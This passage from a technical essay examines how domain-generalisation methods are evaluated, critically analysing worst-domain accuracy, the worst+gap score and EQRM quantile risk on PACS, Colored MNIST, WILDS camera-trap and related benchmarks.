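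Even a convincing pooled result would show how often CORAL wins on a domain, not whether its worst-case accuracy is higher. Each dataset provides one worst-case comparison, between the two algorithms' lowest domain accuracies. CORAL's minimum is higher than ERM's by 1.8 points on VLCS, 2.0 on OfficeHome and 4.1 on TerraIncognita, and lower by 0.5 on PACS. Three wins out of four give a p-value of 0.625.

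### How the training domains change the score

A domain's score also depends on what the model learned from. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, trained several algorithms on two PACS styles and tested them on the other two, for all six possible splits. These are the accuracies for ERM, with each split next to its reverse:

| Training → test | Accuracy | Reverse split | Accuracy | Mean of the two |
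|---|---|---|---|---|
| art, cartoons → photographs, sketches | 86.78 | photographs, sketches → art, cartoons | 83.00 | 84.89 |
| art, photographs → cartoons, sketches | 72.33 | cartoons, sketches → art, photographs | 84.79 | 78.56 |
| art, sketches → cartoons, photographs | 90.71 | cartoons, photographs → art, sketches | 83.45 | 87.08 |

Each row tests all four styles once. If a style's difficulty did not depend on the training pair, the three means would be equal, provided that each split's accuracy is a plain average over its two test styles. The means differ by up to 8.5 points. Cheng and Li give no error bars, but this gap is far larger than the run-to-run variation that DomainBed finds on PACS.

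The same averages also bound the accuracy on individual styles. After training on art and photographs, average accuracy over cartoons and sketches is 72.33%, so accuracy on at least one of them is no higher than that. After training on art and sketches, the average over cartoons and photographs is 90.71%, so accuracy on cartoons is at least 81.4%, even if accuracy on photographs is perfect. By the same reasoning, accuracy on sketches is at least 73.6% after training on art and cartoons. Whichever style scored 72.33% or lower after training on art and photographs therefore scores higher with another training pair, by at least nine points if it was cartoons and at least one point if it was sketches.

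A likely explanation is that cartoons and sketches both consist of outlines and flat areas, so a model trained on one does better on the other. Training on art and photographs leaves out both. Which domain is worst therefore depends partly on which styles the training set lacks. A company that trains on sketches and cartoons would need to worry about different images than one that trains on photographs and art.

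Cheng and Li give one accuracy per split, so their results don't identify the worst style for each training pair. But the worst domain can change with the validation method, even when the training domains stay the same. In the 2020 DomainBed results, ERM's worst PACS style is cartoons (77.9%) with training-domain validation and sketches (73.5%) with leave-one-domain-out validation. GroupDRO's worst location in TerraIncognita is L38 (40.1%) with training-domain validation and L100 (31.8%) with leave-one-domain-out validation.

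GroupDRO also has the lowest worst-split accuracy of the eight algorithms in Cheng and Li's experiment, at 64.6% compared with 72.3% for ERM. On DomainNet in 2020, its accuracy on the worst domain, quick drawings, is 8.8% compared with ERM's 12.8%, a gap well beyond the standard errors. Optimizing for the worst training domain, as GroupDRO does, therefore doesn't guarantee better accuracy on the worst new domain.

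### One test region and one test hospital

WILDS removes some of these difficulties. In FMoW, a single model classifies satellite images from all five world regions, so its lowest regional accuracy is the worst result of an actual classifier. The list of regions is also complete, so no unlisted region can do worse. Koh and colleagues report that ERM averages 53.0% on the test years but only 32.3% in Africa, its worst region, a serious weakness that the average alone would hide.

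The 20-point gap between Africa and the average is obvious in every run, but the order of the algorithms is not, so the worst-region figures are much less useful for ranking them. ERM scores 32.3%, CORAL 31.7%, GroupDRO 30.8% and IRM 30.0%. ERM leads GroupDRO by 1.5 points, which is less than two standard errors, given standard deviations of 1.3 and 0.8 over three runs.

Camelyon17 has one test hospital, so average and worst-domain accuracy are the same. Koh and colleagues trained ERM ten times with different random seeds, and its test accuracy averaged 70.3% with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Two runs that differ only in their seed would therefore typically differ by several points. With ten runs each, GroupDRO's mean of 68.4% is indistinguishable from ERM's. CORAL's mean of 59.5% is clearly lower, but this comparison covers only one hospital, which was chosen deliberately.

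### Cameras with few photographs

Even with 48 test cameras, iWildCam may not support a useful worst-domain ranking, because some cameras have very few photographs. If five cameras had one photograph each and a classifier were right 70% of the time, it would have an 83% chance of getting at least one of the five wrong. One such mistake would make its worst-camera accuracy 0%, so most algorithms would tie at zero.

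A tester can avoid this by reporting averages. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a new method on FMoW and on iWildCam photographs grouped by location, and summarises its gains as overall and group-averaged accuracy, neither of which measures accuracy on the worst locations.

Another way is to set a minimum size, such as 50 photographs per camera, and take the lowest accuracy among the cameras that remain. This removes the meaningless zeros, but not all of the noise. If 48 cameras each had 50 photographs and a true accuracy of 70%, the lowest observed accuracy would still typically be around 55%.

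The filter also changes which tail the tester measures. A camera may have few photographs because animals rarely pass it, because it broke down early or because ecologists installed it recently. Nobody knows in advance whether such cameras are harder or easier than the others. If they are harder, the filter can remove most of the bad tail. The worst tenth of 48 cameras is only about five, and all five could have fewer than 50 photographs. The filtered result holds for cameras with at least 50 photographs, and a paper should say so.

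This choice would affect some methods more than others. LADDER, the method of Jiang and colleagues, trains a separate classifier for each training domain. At a new location, it compares the style of the unlabelled photographs with that of each training domain and gives more weight to the classifiers from the most similar ones. It therefore needs a batch of photographs from the test domain, which standard domain generalisation does not allow. Its error bound includes a term that shrinks as the number of photographs from the new location grows. The bound is therefore weakest for cameras with few photographs, which a size filter would exclude from the test.

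A statistical model can replace the filter by keeping all cameras, estimating how much of the spread in accuracy is sampling noise, and pulling the results for cameras with few images towards the mean accordingly. This uses more of the data, but the estimated tail depends on the assumed distribution of true accuracies.

### When a minimum or a spread is worth reporting

Worst-domain accuracy is most useful when algorithms differ by more than noise could explain. Cheng and Li also trained classifiers on four versions of the MNIST digits (clean, noisy, blurred and low-contrast) and tested each on four new versions: rotated, inverted, thickened and thinned. ERM averages 57.9%, but scores only 9.8% on inverted digits, about the same as guessing. Their own method, which keeps only the parts of the learned features that appear to cause correct predictions, averages 87.4% and has a minimum of 75.8%.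 Noise could not plausibly reverse that order. CDANN averages one point more than another method, MMD, but scores 26.8% on inverted digits, compared with 34.2% for MMD.

Colored MNIST is a similar example in the 2020 DomainBed results. When models are selected with the test-domain oracle, IRM and ERM are within half a point of each other on the first two domains. On the third, where the link between colour and label is reversed, IRM scores 65.2% and ERM 30.0%. The difference between their averages over the three domains is only 12 points. With training-domain validation, both algorithms score about 10% on the third domain, so IRM's advantage in worst-domain accuracy depends on a selection rule that uses test data.

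Some papers instead report the spread of accuracy across test domains. *DGSAM* (2025), for example, gives the standard deviation alongside the average. This is a reasonable aim, since users may prefer a model that works about equally well everywhere, but unusually good domains increase the standard deviation just as bad ones do. ERM's standard deviation on PACS is 7.0 points, and photographs, its best domain, account for 69% of the squared deviations. If its accuracy on photographs fell from 97.2% to 90%, the standard deviation would drop to 4.1 points, even though accuracy had not improved on any domain.

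A low minimum can refute a claim that an algorithm works on new domains in general, but a high minimum over four domains cannot establish it, because four domains are too few to bound the tail. A safer way to rank algorithms is to choose a hard domain, such as sketches, before the experiment and compare the algorithms on it with the same training domains and many runs. This removes the bias from picking the lowest of several noisy scores and gives a result about sketches that other researchers can check.

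## Can a different summary of the same few domains predict the worst case?

The highest error on a few tested domains tends to underestimate the true maximum, so a tester could add a margin to it. The spread of the observed errors gives some idea of how large that margin should be. In *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a score called worst+gap, which they propose as a replacement for the average.

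### The worst+gap score

Write $E_e$ for the error rate on domain $e$ in leave-one-domain-out testing, and $m$ for the number of domains. The score is the highest error plus a share of the gap between the highest and the lowest:

$$\max_e E_e+\frac{\max_e E_e-\min_e E_e}{m-2}$$

Lower scores are better, and the formula requires at least three domains. On PACS, which has four, the margin is half the gap. DomainBed's 2021 accuracies give these scores:

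| Algorithm | Highest error (sketches) | Lowest error (photographs) | Gap | Worst+gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20.7 | 2.8 | 17.9 | 29.65 |
| CORAL | 21.2 | 2.5 | 18.7 | 30.55 |
| GroupDRO | 21.7 | 3.3 | 18.4 | 30.90 |

ERM ranks ahead of CORAL, as it does on worst-domain accuracy. Its lead grows from 0.5 to 0.9 points, but the noise also grows. With four domains, the score multiplies the highest error by 1.5, so a standard error of 1.0 points on sketches becomes 1.5 points.

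Ranking algorithms by worst+gap is equivalent to ranking them by

$$\max_e E_e-\frac{1}{m-1}\min_e E_e$$

On PACS, the worst+gap score depends only on the highest and lowest domain errors, and it subtracts the lowest with a third of the weight given to the highest. An algorithm can therefore get a worse score by improving on its easiest domain. Yeom and colleagues list PACS accuracies for two newer methods, BoDA and SAGM, which are both 80.2% accurate on their worst domain. BoDA has the better worst+gap score (28.6 against 28.7, where lower is better) only because it is less accurate on photographs (97.8% against 98.0%).

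The effect is stronger with three domains. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results on Colored MNIST, ARM beats ERM on every domain, but its worst+gap score is worse (161.6 for ARM, 152.9 for ERM). Both scores exceed 100, so neither can be a literal estimate of an error rate.

Penalising ARM makes some sense here. It reaches 82.0% on its best domain, more than shape alone allows, so it must have used colour, which misleads a classifier when its link with the label reverses. High accuracy on an easy domain is therefore a warning sign in this case, but there is no obvious reason why high accuracy on photographs would be.

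Hwang and colleagues motivate the gap term with a similar example. Suppose a tester has three domains, in which colour predicts the label with 80%, 85% and 90% accuracy, and shape predicts it with 75% accuracy everywhere. The colour classifier has the higher worst-domain accuracy, but it would fail completely if the colours reversed. The gap alone is also a poor criterion, because a classifier that guesses at random is equally bad everywhere and so has no gap. Worst+gap, which adds the gap to the worst-domain error, is 20 + 10 = 30 for the colour classifier and 25 + 0 = 25 for the shape classifier, so the shape classifier has the better (lower) score.

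This works only because there are so few domains. With five domains spread over the same range, the colour classifier scores 20 + 10/3, or about 23.3, and beats the shape classifier. The margin shrinks as domains are added because the formula counts each one as new evidence about the whole population, even if it closely resembles the others.

### Two theorems about a fixed model

Hwang and colleagues support the score with two theorems, each about one fixed model tested on random domains. The first assumes that the model's domain risks follow a uniform distribution between a lower limit $a$ and an upper limit $b$. The highest of $m$ risks then has the expected value

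$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_e R^e\right]=\frac{a+mb}{m+1}$$

This is lower than $b$ by $(b-a)/(m+1)$. Solving for $b$, they conclude that with probability at least $1-\delta^2$

$$b=\frac{m+1}{m}\max_e R^e+O\!\left(\frac{b-a}{m\delta}\right)$$

The theorem's main term is 1.25 times the highest observed risk when there are four domains, and it does not contain the gap. Hwang and colleagues connect the theorem to the gap through the error term, which contains $b-a$. The connection is loose because an error term limits how wrong an estimate can be but doesn't justify adding a particular margin.

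The error term can also be large. If a model's error were 40% to 41% on every domain, multiplying the highest of four errors by 1.25 would predict a worst error of about 51%. At 95% confidence with four domains, the inequality in the proof allows the error term to be 1.4 times the range from $a$ to $b$, so it rules out almost nothing.

If the risks are uniform, the expected gap is $(b-a)(m-1)/(m+1)$, so the standard correction adds the gap divided by $m-1$ to the highest risk. This gives an estimate of $b$ that is right on average, which for ERM on PACS is 26.7%. Worst+gap divides by $m-2$ instead and is slightly too high on average, but with four uniform draws it still falls below the true maximum 30% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would require adding about 1.7 times the gap to the highest risk, which would put ERM's estimated worst error on PACS at 51%.

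Four values cannot show whether risks are uniform, but the 48 camera traps on which Eastwood and colleagues tested ERM suggest that they often are not. If the risks had been uniform, their mean would have been at least about half of the maximum. It was a quarter, 1.31 against 5.25, because a few cameras were much worse than the rest. (These risks are average losses, so uniformity might fit error rates better.)

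The second theorem assumes that the observed extremes are close to the true ones. The highest observed risk must lie within $(b-a)/m$ of $b$, and the lowest within the same distance of $a$. The true range then exceeds the observed gap $g$ by at most $2(b-a)/m$, which gives

$$b-a\le\frac{m}{m-2}\,g,\qquad b\le\max_e R^e+\frac{b-a}{m}\le\max_e R^e+\frac{g}{m-2}$$

The last expression is the worst+gap score. The algebra is correct, but the derivation assumes most of what the tester wants to find out, which is how far the worst observed domain is from the true worst.

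The assumption often fails even in favourable conditions. Four uniform draws all miss the top quarter of the range with probability $0.75^4$, or 32%, and they come close enough to both ends only 43% of the time. Adding domains doesn't help, because the permitted distance shrinks as $m$ grows, and the failure rate at the upper end rises towards 37%. The failure rate is much higher if bad domains are rare and far from the rest, because four random domains will usually miss them all.

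### From the tested models to the one in use

The theorems concern a single model, but each error in the score comes from a different model, trained with a different domain left out. Hwang and colleagues want to predict the worst error of another model, trained on all the available domains. They have to assume that the leave-one-domain-out errors can stand in for this final model's errors on new domains.

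The extra training domain probably helps. Wang et al. (2024) found in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains* that accuracy on unseen domains in DomainBed rises consistently with the number of training domains. They measured accuracy in general, so worst-case accuracy may not improve by the same amount.

The final PACS model has also trained on sketches, the domain that determines the score. ERM's 20.7% error on sketches comes from models that had not trained on them. The final model's worst domain will probably be some other style, and the error on sketches is only indirect evidence of how badly it will do there.

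### Testing the score against a known worst case

To test whether worst+gap works in practice, Hwang and colleagues built five datasets in which they could measure the worst error directly. They trained all fourteen DomainBed algorithms on a few domains, with default hyperparameters, and then measured each final model's highest error over a much larger set of domains, which they call the ideal measure. They compared its ranking with the rankings by worst+gap and by average error, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

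SR-CMNIST (Scale and Ratio controllable CMNIST) extends Colored MNIST to 101 domains. Like the original, it flips a quarter of the labels at random, so a classifier that recognises shapes perfectly is still wrong 25% of the time. It then colours each digit according to its label, but reverses the colour with probability $e$. The 101 domains have $e$ = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.

The given domains come from two clusters. In the larger one $e$ lies between 0.8 and 0.9, and in the smaller one between 0.1 and 0.2, where the colours indicate the opposite labels. Hwang and colleagues varied the ratio between the clusters (3:1, 4:1 or 5:1) and multiplied the number of domains in each by 1, 2, 3 or 4, which gave 12 combinations with between 4 and 24 given domains.

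C-Cats&Dogs and L-CIFAR10 follow the same plan but use photographs. The misleading cue is the colour of the picture in C-Cats&Dogs and a coloured line in L-CIFAR10. Each dataset has 101 domains, of which five are given.

PACS-corrupted and VLCS-corrupted contain no such cue. To build them, Hwang and colleagues applied 15 standard image corruptions to each dataset's four original domains, which gives 64 domains per dataset, including the clean versions. They chose one random corruption for each original domain to get four given domains, or two to get eight. In a further test on PACS-corrupted, they left one of the four styles out of the given domains.

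The table averages their Spearman correlations with the true worst error over random seeds and, for the first three datasets, over ratios.

| Dataset | Given domains | Worst+gap | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-CMNIST, scale 1 | 4 to 6 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| SR-CMNIST, scale 2 | 8 to 12 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| SR-CMNIST, scale 3 | 12 to 18 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| SR-CMNIST, scale 4 | 16 to 24 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
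| C-Cats&Dogs | 5 | 0.46 | −0.27 |
| L-CIFAR10 | 5 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| PACS-corrupted | 4 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| PACS-corrupted | 8 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| PACS-corrupted, one style missing | 3 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| PACS-corrupted, one style missing | 6 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| VLCS-corrupted | 4 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| VLCS-corrupted | 8 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Worst+gap has the higher correlation in every row. The most striking result comes from SR-CMNIST with six given domains in a 5:1 ratio, where worst+gap has a correlation of 0.600 and the average has a correlation of −0.458. In that test, algorithms with a better average tended to have a worse true worst case.

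A simple calculation suggests why. A classifier that used only colour would have an average error of 15% in the five majority domains and 90% in the remaining one, which averages to 27.5% across all six. A classifier that read shapes perfectly would average 25%. These averages are close, but the true worst-case errors are 100% for the colour classifier and 25% for the shape classifier. A classifier that relied on shape but misread some digits could easily have a higher average error than the colour classifier.

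On PACS-corrupted with the usual four given domains, the advantage is only 0.05. The correlation of worst+gap ranges from 0.420 to 0.918 over three seeds, so the seed matters much more than the choice between the two measures. Still, worst+gap has the higher Spearman correlation in all 18 runs on the corrupted datasets, although the runs are not independent because they share algorithms and images.

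Hwang and colleagues also checked how often each measure identifies the algorithm with the lowest true worst error on SR-CMNIST. They report that worst+gap succeeded in 25 of 36 cases (12 combinations with three seeds each) and the average in 9, but their printed results contain 26 successes for worst+gap. On C-Cats&Dogs, the algorithm chosen using worst+gap had a true worst error 10.1 points above the best available, compared with 39.3 points for the average. On L-CIFAR10, the differences were 2.1 points for worst+gap and 3.0 for the average.

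### Why the coloured datasets favour the score

On SR-CMNIST, always choosing GroupDRO without looking at any test results would identify the best algorithm more often than worst+gap does, so the success rate there is less impressive than it looks. GroupDRO is the true best algorithm in 28 of the 36 cases, and VREx, which penalises differences in risk between training domains, is best in the other eight. GroupDRO suits this dataset because concentrating on the worst training domain makes it give weight to the minority with reversed colours. On ordinary PACS, GroupDRO has the worst score of the three algorithms compared above.

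SR-CMNIST also fits the theory unusually well. For any fixed classifier, the expected error changes linearly as $e$ goes from 0 to 1, because $e$ only sets the share of digits with reversed colours. Over 101 evenly spaced domains, the errors are therefore spread evenly, as the first theorem assumes. The worst domain is always at one end of the range, and the given domains include examples near both ends. These properties are not guaranteed when the domains are hospitals or cameras.

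In a harder test on C-Cats&Dogs, all five given domains belong to the majority. The correlation for worst+gap falls to 0.253, with a standard deviation of 0.397 over three seeds, and the correlation for the average is lower still, at −0.482. On L-CIFAR10, the same change does not lower the correlation for worst+gap, which reaches 0.808.

Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their score is also less reliable on SR-CMNIST when there are few given domains. At scale 1, which has four to six domains, its values are far from the true worst errors. For example, with four given domains, the colour classifier described above would have a worst+gap score of 90 + 80/2 = 130, although its true worst error is 100%. Most of the standard datasets also have four to six domains, so the score is least reliable at the size where people would most want to use it.

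A fairer rival than the average is the highest error alone, because it also aims at the worst case. Hwang and colleagues compared the two, along with the gap alone, on the three datasets with misleading cues:

| Dataset | Highest error alone | Gap alone | Worst+gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR-CMNIST | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| C-Cats&Dogs | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| L-CIFAR10 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mean | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

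Worst+gap comes second on two datasets and first on the third. Hwang and colleagues call it the most robust of the three measures, which is a fair reading of the table, but its advantage comes almost entirely from L-CIFAR10. Without that dataset, worst+gap and the gap alone would both average 0.68. They don't compare the three measures on PACS-corrupted or VLCS-corrupted, where the comparison would matter most, so much of the improvement over the average there may come from using the highest error.

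They also suggest that averaging explains why ERM looked competitive in DomainBed. On SR-CMNIST, ERM's true worst error is far higher than the best algorithm's, but their average errors are almost the same. This explanation doesn't easily extend to PACS, where ERM compares better with CORAL on worst+gap than on the average.

### Other assumptions, other margins

Worst+gap is one of many ways to estimate an unobserved tail from a few results. Another is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. *DGSAM* (2025) recommends reporting both the mean and the standard deviation, because a high average may come from test domains that closely resemble the training data. Estimating a quantile from them requires assuming the shape of the distribution. For a normal distribution, the 0.95 quantile is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

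The choice of shape has a large effect. ERM's four error rates on PACS have a mean of 14.5% and a sample standard deviation of 8.1 points. If the four styles were random draws, one could fit any of the following distributions, which all have this mean and standard deviation:

| Assumed shape of the risk distribution | 0.95 quantile of error | Highest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, with its long tail towards low errors | 22.2% | 22.6% |
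| Uniform | 27.2% | 28.6% |
| Normal | 27.9% | no limit below 100% |
| Lognormal | 29.9% | no limit below 100% |
| Exponential, with its long tail towards high errors | 30.7% | no limit below 100% |
| Two groups, with just over one domain in twenty in the bad group | about 50% | about 50% |

The last row is the extreme case. If slightly fewer than 95% of domains had an error of about 12.6% and the rest had an error of about 50%, the mean and standard deviation would be the same as for PACS. The one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality implies that no distribution with that mean and standard deviation can have a 0.95 quantile above 49.9%.

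The four observed errors look most like the shape in the first row, since three lie between 15% and 21% and the fourth is 2.8%. This is weak evidence, because four draws from any of the other shapes could easily look similar. ERM's worst+gap score of 29.65 falls within the range of these estimates. It equals the mean plus about 1.9 standard deviations, or roughly the 0.97 quantile of the fitted normal distribution.

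Like worst+gap, the mean error plus a multiple of the standard deviation can get worse when error on an easy domain falls. For ERM on PACS, a slightly lower error on photographs makes the score worse if the multiple is larger than about 0.5. *DGSAM* reports that its method slightly reduces accuracy on photographs compared with ERM while clearly improving it on the other three styles. Both changes would improve a score based on spread, even though the first is a loss of accuracy.

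A tester can also assume that only certain parts of the process that generates the data may change between domains. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) searches the domains compatible with such assumptions for the one on which a given classifier does worst. In one simulated example, two classifiers that did well on the training domains also did well on every compatible domain, while a third had an error of 90% on the worst one. This approach suits cases with few domains because it does not require bad domains to appear in the test set. But its guarantee covers only the changes that the assumptions allow, and the assumptions are much harder to specify for drawing styles than for a simulation.

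Worst+gap seems to have attracted few users and little published criticism since 2024. Yeom and colleagues (2026) still print the best averages in bold. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026), on detecting fake news across topics such as science and military affairs, reports worst-domain accuracy next to the average without combining them. On the Weibo21 dataset, two detectors have almost the same average accuracy, 91.58% and 91.63%, but score 86.96% and 89.66% on their worst topics. Worst-domain accuracy shows this difference without assuming anything about topics outside the dataset, and it doesn't penalize a detector for doing well on an easy topic.

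## What do quantile comparisons show when there are many test domains?

With dozens or thousands of test domains, a tester can calculate a high quantile of risk directly from the results instead of extrapolating it from four or six values. Three WILDS datasets have enough test domains for this: wildlife photographs from 48 cameras, molecules from 43,793 scaffolds and product reviews by 1,334 people. Eastwood and colleagues used the first two to test EQRM (empirical quantile risk minimisation), their algorithm for training a model to have low quantile risk. Koh and colleagues report a tail measure for the third.

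### How EQRM trains a model

The goal of quantile risk minimisation is a predictor whose risk at level $\alpha$ is as low as possible. Nobody can compute that risk directly, because the domain distribution $Q$ is unknown. EQRM estimates it from the $m$ training domains and repeats these steps:

1. Compute the current predictor's average loss on each training domain, which gives the risks $\hat R_1,\dots,\hat R_m$.
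2. Replace each risk with a bell curve of width $h$ and average the curves (kernel density estimation).
3. Find the risk $q$ that a share $\alpha$ of the averaged distribution lies below.
4. Adjust the predictor's parameters to make $q$ slightly smaller.

With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, $q$ is the solution of

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\left(\frac{q-\hat R_i}{h}\right)=\alpha$$

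Differentiating this equation with $h$ held fixed shows how much each domain matters in step 4. A small change in $\hat R_i$ moves $q$ in proportion to the height of domain $i$'s bell curve at $q$. Domains with risks near the quantile therefore get the most weight, and domains far above or below it get little. GroupDRO, by contrast, always gives the most weight to the worst domain.

The usual rules make the width $h$ proportional to the spread of the training risks. This amounts to assuming that the more a predictor's risk varies across the training domains, the further its risk on a new domain could exceed the worst training risk. If the risk is the same on every training domain, the width is zero and the estimate allows no higher risk on a new one.

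Colored MNIST illustrates the effect. Suppose one classifier uses only colour and another uses only shape, and colour gives the right label for 90% of digits in one training domain and 80% in the other.

| Classifier | Errors on the two training domains | 0.9 quantile without smoothing | 0.9 quantile with smoothing | Error when colour is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 10%, 20% | 20% | 25.7% | 90% |
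| Shape | 25%, 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Without smoothing, the colour classifier has the lower quantile at every level. With Gaussian-rule smoothing, the shape classifier has the lower quantile at every level above about 0.88. The smoothed estimate still greatly understates how badly the colour classifier can perform, because it gives an error of 90% almost no probability. EQRM can therefore pick the better predictor without estimating the tail well.

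The experimental results match this calculation. Eastwood and colleagues tested each method on the domain with reversed colours, where ERM was 27.9% accurate, GroupDRO 29.0% and EQRM 71.4%. ERM trained on grey digits, so that it could not use colour, reached 72.1%. VREx, an older method that penalises the variance of risk across the training domains, did about as well as EQRM, at 71.6%. EQRM needed some ERM training first; from a random start it reached only 53.4%.

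The similarity to VREx is not a coincidence. If EQRM fits a single normal distribution to the risks instead of averaging bell curves, it minimises

$$\hat\mu+\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\,\hat\sigma$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the training risks. The multiplier of $\hat\sigma$ is 1.28 at $\alpha=0.9$ and 2.33 at $\alpha=0.99$, and it grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Eastwood and colleagues prove that EQRM then converges to a predictor with the same risk on every training domain, provided that one exists. In linear models that meet further conditions, this predictor uses only the causes of the label.

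One of those conditions is that the causal predictor has the same risk in every domain. This condition would fail for camera traps if some cameras took blurrier pictures, since even the best possible classifier would make more mistakes on them. A classifier could then equalize its risks only by doing worse than it could on the clearer pictures. A high $\alpha$ can therefore reduce accuracy on easy domains without improving it on hard ones.

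### A simulation with known quantiles

EQRM can be checked against the truth in the linear model from the first section, where $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $X_2$ is a noisy measurement of $Y$. Eastwood and colleagues simulate this model, drawing the standard deviation of the measurement noise, $\sigma_2$, from a lognormal distribution with parameters 0 and 0.5 and fixing the other variances at $\sigma_1^2=1$ and $\sigma_Y^2=2$.

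The best predictor for each quantile has a simple formula. Risk rises with $\sigma_2^2$, so the quantile risk at level $\alpha$ is the risk in a domain where $\sigma_2^2$ equals its own $\alpha$-quantile, $v_\alpha$. Setting $\beta_1=1-\beta_2$ removes the first term of the risk, and what remains is $2(1-\beta_2)^2+\beta_2^2v_\alpha$. This is smallest at

$$\beta_2=\frac{2}{2+v_\alpha}$$

Taking 0.5 as the standard deviation of $\log\sigma_2$, $v_\alpha$ is 1 at the median, 3.6 at the 0.9 quantile and 10.2 at the 0.99 quantile. The best predictors then have these risks:

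| Predictor minimises | Weight on $X_2$ | Mean risk | Median risk | 0.9 quantile | 0.99 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mean risk | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.49 | 3.49 |
| median risk | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 1.82 | 4.77 |
| 0.9 quantile | 0.36 | 1.04 | 0.95 | 1.29 | 2.13 |
| 0.99 quantile | 0.16 | 1.44 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| maximum risk | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Here the choice of $\alpha$ involves a trade-off. Choosing the model with the best 0.9 quantile instead of the one with the best mean lowers that quantile by 0.20 and raises the mean by 0.13. EQRM reproduced this pattern with 1,000 training domains. For each true quantile, the model trained with the matching $\alpha$ had the lowest risk, and the weight on $X_2$ fell towards zero as $\alpha$ approached 1.

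A standard approximation shows how much accuracy the estimates lose with fewer domains. In a random sample of $m$ domains, the observed $\alpha$-quantile corresponds to a true level that varies around $\alpha$ with standard error

$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{m}}$$

For the 0.9 quantile, this is about 0.01 with 1,000 domains and 0.03 with 100. The best weight on $X_2$ is 0.36. Ignoring the smoothing, a model fitted to the observed quantile would usually have a weight between 0.33 and 0.38 with 1,000 domains, and between 0.26 and 0.42 with 100. That error is moderate, but the calculation assumes that the domains are independent draws from one known family, which no real dataset guarantees.

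### Risk on 48 camera traps

For iWildCam, Eastwood and colleagues trained each method on 243 cameras and measured its risk on 48 others. The subscript gives the level $\alpha$ used in training.

| Method | Mean risk | Median | 0.75 quantile | 0.9 quantile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 1.24 | 1.86 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| GroupDRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 2.18 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
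| CORAL | 1.27 | 0.73 | 2.12 | 2.66 | 4.98 |
| EQRM₀.₂₅ | 2.03 | 2.70 | 3.01 | 3.48 | 5.26 |
| EQRM₀.₅₀ | 1.11 | 0.68 | 1.71 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| EQRM₀.₇₅ | 1.05 | 0.68 | 1.50 | 2.35 | 5.45 |
| EQRM₀.₉₀ | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM₀.₉₉ | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

EQRM with $\alpha=0.9$ clearly does better than ERM. Its risk is 34% lower at the 0.9 quantile, 25% lower on average and 15% lower at the maximum. ERM has the lower risk at only one of the quantiles that Eastwood and colleagues report, the minimum, which is the risk on the easiest camera.

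If the loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for classification, a model that gave all 182 species equal probability would have a risk of $\ln 182=5.20$ on every camera. ERM's risk on its worst camera is therefore about as high as that of a model that ignores the pictures, and EQRM's 4.48 is only modestly lower. Because cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, a model can also lower its risk at a given quantile by being less confident, without improving its accuracy.

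It is less clear that EQRM did better because it targeted the tail. The version trained for the median has a 0.9 quantile of 2.15, almost two thirds of the way from ERM's 2.73 to the 1.81 of the version trained for the 0.9 quantile. It also has a lower maximum, 4.11. Something else about EQRM must therefore explain part of the gain, and it may be the weighting. EQRM computes one risk per camera, however many photographs the camera took, whereas ERM gives a camera with thousands of photographs far more influence than one with ten. Comparing EQRM with a method that minimises the mean risk over cameras would separate the effect of weighting from that of targeting the tail.

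Eastwood and colleagues write that EQRM tends to optimise the quantile it was trained for, which holds for the two highest levels but not for the other three. The version with $\alpha=0.25$ has a higher 0.25 quantile than any other version of EQRM (0.46) and even than ERM (0.42). The versions trained for the median and the 0.75 quantile do worse at those levels than the version trained for the 0.9 quantile.

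EQRM's improvement over ERM at the 0.9 quantile is uncertain. If the 48 cameras are independent draws, which Eastwood and colleagues doubt, there is about a 95% chance that the true 0.9 quantile lies between the ninth-highest observed risk and the highest. For ERM, this interval starts between 2.25 and 2.73 and ends at 5.25. For EQRM with $\alpha=0.9$, it starts between 1.26 and 1.81 and ends at 4.48, so the two intervals overlap for most of their length.

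That makes the comparison look weaker than it probably is. Both models were tested on the same cameras, so if EQRM had the lower risk on nearly all of them, the improvement could be convincing even though neither quantile is known precisely. Separate quantiles do not show whether it did, because the cameras that determine ERM's 0.9 quantile may not be the ones that determine EQRM's. Each camera's risk under both methods would be more informative.

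The maxima are less reliable. They go from 5.26 to 4.11, 5.45, 4.48 and 3.55 as $\alpha$ rises, with no consistent trend, and Eastwood and colleagues give no error bars for them. Each maximum comes from one camera, which may have supplied very few photographs. If the published 0.99 quantiles come from linear interpolation, the second-worst camera has a risk of about 4.7 for ERM and 3.7 for EQRM with $\alpha=0.9$.

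### Forty-four thousand molecules, one per domain

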